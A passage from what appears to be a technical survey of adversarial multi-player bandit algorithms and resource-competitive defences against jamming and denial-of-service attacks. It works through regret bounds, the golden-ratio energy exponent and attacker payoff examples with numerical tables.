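C·N² + C·K·log(K²H)/Δ².

Here Δ is the difference in average reward between the worst channel the defenders should use and the best one they should leave alone. If the defenders can tell an attacker's collisions from their own, a variant called RESYNC2 lowers the bound to the order of

C·K + K·log(K²H)/Δ².

The table applies both formulas to three defenders and ten channels over a million rounds, with Δ = 0.2 and constants set to 1. The defenders could earn at most 3 million in that time.

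| Collisions caused by the attacker | RESYNC | RESYNC2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46,000 | 4,700 |
| 100 | 461,000 | 5,600 |

The horizon matters much less than the number of collisions. Making it a hundred times longer raises the RESYNC figures by only about 25%.

Mahesh and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to C, and call RESYNC optimal in that sense. But a proportional loss can still be very large relative to the attacker's effort. In this example, their lower bound is 0.06 of regret per collision, while RESYNC's upper bound is about 4,600. An epoch lasts about 38,000 rounds, and a single collision while the defenders are sampling channels makes all of them repeat the epoch. An attacker could therefore keep them exploring for the full million rounds with 26 well-timed collisions.

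With RESYNC2, each further collision adds only about 10 to the bound. Attackers cannot falsify RESYNC2's messages, so the defenders never have to explore again once they have finished.

### Why attacks on coordination do more harm

Some devices cannot detect collisions and observe only their own reward, so a reward of zero could mean a collision, a bad channel or an attack. Shi and Shen (2020), in *On No-Sensing Adversarial Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits with Collision Communications*, study this case with algorithms that alternate between communicating and exploring.

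An attack during exploration leaves the devices coordinated on separate channels, but an attack during communication can corrupt the message that tells them which channels to use. They may then collide with each other throughout the next exploration phase, so one corrupted message could spoil 1,000 rounds if the phase is that long.

Shi and Shen use the term attackability for how far the environment can disrupt communication in this way. One measure is the longest run of zero rewards on a channel. If the longest run is about H^α rounds out of H, regret grows roughly as H^((2+α)/3) when the devices know α, and as H^((5+α)/6) when they have to estimate it. With α at 0.7 and a million rounds, a run can last about 16,000 rounds, and the two expressions come to about 250,000 and 500,000. In this example, the figure doubles when the devices don't know how severe the attacks can be.

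*Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (Gan, 2026) removes the need to limit attackability. Gan proves that regret can grow as √H, up to logarithmic factors, which refutes a 2020 conjecture that H^(2/3) was the best possible rate.

The proof works because an attacker who blocks a message by setting rewards to zero also removes rewards that the devices could have missed. In a round where g channels still give rewards, communicating adds at most g to the devices' regret. The message makes progress with probability at least g/(8mK), where m is the number of devices and K is the number of channels. The expected regret per step of progress is therefore at most 8mK, or 240 for three devices and ten channels, however the attacker times the zeros.

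This argument bounds only regret, which does not count the traffic lost when a jammer blocks every channel. The proof also assumes that the attacker fixes its plan in advance. Against an adaptive attacker, devices without a shared source of randomness can suffer regret proportional to H, even if there are only two and they can detect collisions. The logarithmic factors also make the bound so large that, for three devices, ten channels and a million rounds, it exceeds the most the devices could earn, even with a constant of 1.

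Protecting the coordination messages is a more direct solution. Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks*, give the devices some one-bit messages that attackers cannot touch, in a number that grows with log H. Regret is then on the order of

(log H)^(1+δ) + W,

where δ is a constant between 0 and 1, and W is the number of rounds in which an attacker blocks at least one channel. An attacked round adds a limited loss instead of forcing the devices to repeat a long epoch. W also includes attacks that hit nobody, so it reflects a jammer's air time better than C does.

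### Delivering a message for less than the jammer spends

King and colleagues study how to get a single message past a jammer. Sending, listening and jamming each cost 1 per time slot, and sleeping is free. The jammer can block any slot and knows everything both sides did in earlier slots. If the jammer spends T in total, the sender and receiver each spend on the order of T^0.62 in expectation, and the message is certain to arrive. Neither side needs to know T. Both sides follow fixed rules with some random choices and do not learn, but a learning system could use this defence to carry its messages.

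The sender and receiver are each active in only a few slots, chosen at random, because if they were active in every slot they would spend at least as much as the jammer. If each is active in about 200 slots of a 10,000-slot phase, they will both be active in the same slot about four times on average. If the jammer blocks half of the phase, about two of these shared slots remain, and the chance that the message fails to get through is at most 14%. To raise the chance of failure above 14%, the jammer has to block more than 5,000 slots, while the sender and receiver are each active in about 200.

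If every phase had the same length, this advantage would stop growing, because each side would spend as much in each new phase as in the one before. King and colleagues therefore make each phase longer than the previous one by a constant factor. Most of each side's spending then falls in the last phase that the jammer blocks, and the defender's advantage grows with the length of that phase.

### Where the golden ratio comes from

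The sender also needs to know when to stop. After each sending phase, a receiver that still lacks the message requests another attempt, and the sender stops if it hears silence. A jammer cannot fake silence, but it can fake requests after the message has arrived, which makes the sender continue unnecessarily. Authenticating the requests would not help, because the sender has to treat noise as a possible request.

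The solution is to make the receiver transmit throughout a long request phase, of which the sender checks only about four slots at random. A jammer must fill most of the phase to fake a request reliably.

In round i, let the sending phase last 2^(ci) slots, and let the receiver spend about 2^(bi) and the sender 2^(ai). For their active slots to coincide often enough, a + b must equal c. The jammer then has two possible attacks:

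- **Blocking the message** costs about 2^(ci) and makes the receiver spend 2^(bi), which is the jammer's cost raised to the power b/c.
- **Faking a request** costs about 2^(bi) and makes the sender spend 2^(ai), which is the jammer's cost raised to the power a/b.

Lowering one of these exponents raises the other, so the best design makes them equal. If x stands for c/b, which then also equals b/a, dividing a + b = c by b gives

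1/x + 1 = x.

The positive solution is the golden ratio, x ≈ 1.618, so both exponents, which equal 1/x, are about 0.62. According to King and colleagues, later work proved that no algorithm can achieve a lower exponent in this setting. If the jammer cannot interfere with requests, the exponent falls to 0.5.

The table ignores constants, which could cancel the advantage in a small attack.

| Jammer spends (T) | Each side spends (T^0.62) | Share of jammer's spending | Each side, if requests are safe (T^0.5) |
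|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 17% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 302 | 3% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,248 | 0.5% | 1,000 |

The energy saving comes with a long wait. King and colleagues' limit on the expected time before both sides can stop is on the order of T^1.62 slots. If T is 1,000,000, this is about 5.2 billion slots, or 13 hours at 9 microseconds per slot, while the jammer transmits for only 9 seconds. Most of that wait can come after the message has arrived, while the jammer fakes requests. To delay the message itself, the jammer must block at least half of each sending phase, so the message's delay grows only in proportion to T.

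### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires sending, listening and jamming to use the same amount of energy to within a constant factor. For one common type of sensor radio, King and colleagues give 38 milliwatts for sending, 35 for listening and 0.015 for sleeping. A jammer plugged into the mains may use similar power, but a unit of energy matters much less to its owner than to the owner of a battery-powered sensor.

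A reactive jammer could wait for the sender's 200 transmissions in the phase of 10,000 slots and block only those, so it would use no more resources than the sender. King and colleagues therefore need other traffic on the channel to hide the message. Their proof assumes that other devices transmit at random in about two thirds of the slots. The jammer must then listen to part of a transmission to find out whether it matters, which uses about as many resources as jamming it. This traffic works like the decoys in the earlier section, except that it uses none of the sender's resources.

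### Later results

When one device broadcasts to many others, the group can share the energy needed to withstand jamming. Chen and Zheng (2019), in *Fast and Resource Competitive Broadcast in Multi-channel Radio Networks*, describe a 2014 algorithm that limits each of n devices to about √(T/n) units of energy when the jammer uses T. Their own algorithm uses the same energy per device but spreads the broadcast over n/2 channels, which reduces the time from about T + n slots to about T/n. With 100 devices and a jammer that uses 1,000,000 units, each device uses about 100, and the broadcast takes about 10,000 slots instead of 1,000,000. *Broadcasting Competitively against Adaptive Adversary in Multi-channel Radio Networks* (2020) extends the approach to jammers that can react to what happens during the broadcast, which the 2019 paper assumes they cannot do.

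*Bankrupting DoS Attackers* (Chakraborty, Islam and colleagues, 2022; presented at a conference in 2025) applies the idea to a server that an attacker floods with requests. The server charges a fee for each request, such as a computation by the sender. The fee starts at 1 and rises by 1 with every request served, then resets when the server estimates that an honest request has arrived.

Suppose an attacker sends 100 requests and an honest client then sends one before the fee resets. The attacker pays 1 + 2 + … + 100, or 5,050. The client pays 101, and the server spends 1 on each of the 101 requests, so the defenders spend 202 in total. If the attacker spends B and there are g honest requests, the defenders' cost is on the order of √(B(g + 1)) + g when the estimates are accurate. In simulations, the defenders' cost was close to twice this expression.

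The server only has to estimate how many honest requests arrived, without identifying them, and a learned detector could supply the estimate. Poor estimates weaken the defence. In simulations with an attacker spending 10 million, estimates that could be wrong by a factor of 32 raised the ratio of the defenders' cost to the attacker's about 15-fold.

Chakraborty and colleagues point out that even with a filter that stops 99.9% of bad requests, the defender's cost is proportional to the attack. A defence whose cost grows more slowly eventually costs less than the filter, but the attack may have to be very large before it does. If each bad request costs the attacker 1, an attack of 1 million costs a defender with this filter about 1,000. The fitted formula gives about 2,800 for the rising fee, even with only one honest request. At 100 million, the filter costs about 100,000 and the fee about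 28,000. A defender can also use both methods together.

### When a favourable ratio does not deter

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a defender with this kind of advantage could outlast an attacker with a similar budget. They also describe a zero-sum game in which the attacker does best to spend nothing, citing Gupta, Saia and Young's *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (2020) for the details. Because the game is zero-sum, the attacker's spending counts as a gain for the defender. An attacker who values the damage at more than the defender loses from it may still find attacking worthwhile.

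To test this, suppose an attack on the message defence makes each side lose exactly T^0.62, and the attacker values each unit of one side's loss at v. The attacker's payoff is then v·T^0.62 − T.

| Value of a unit of damage (v) | Attacker's best spending | Damage | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 122 | 20 | 75 |
| 100 | 52,000 | 840 | 32,000 |

When v is 100, the attacker spends 62 times as much as the victim and still makes a large profit. Actual damage may be below the ceiling, making the attack less attractive, but showing that it is unprofitable requires an estimate of v.

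A jammer can also overcome the unfavourable ratio if it has much more energy than the device. On the same curve, a device with 1,000 units of energy runs out when the jammer has used about 69,000, so the jammer needs about 69 times as much energy as the device.

Several small attacks can do more damage than one large attack, because the first units of spending do the most harm. If the sender and receiver start over with each message, a jammer with a budget of 1,000,000 could spend 100 on each of 10,000 messages instead of all of it on one. The upper bound on each side's total loss would then rise from about 5,200 to about 174,000.

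The ratio also depends on which costs the attacker pays repeatedly. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of attackers who create many false identities, distinguishes resources an attacker must buy again each period from those it can reuse. With reusable resources, the cost of the attack stops growing with time. If a jammer's main expense is its transmitter and electricity is cheap, a defence that forces it to transmit for ten times as long may barely increase the attacker's costs.
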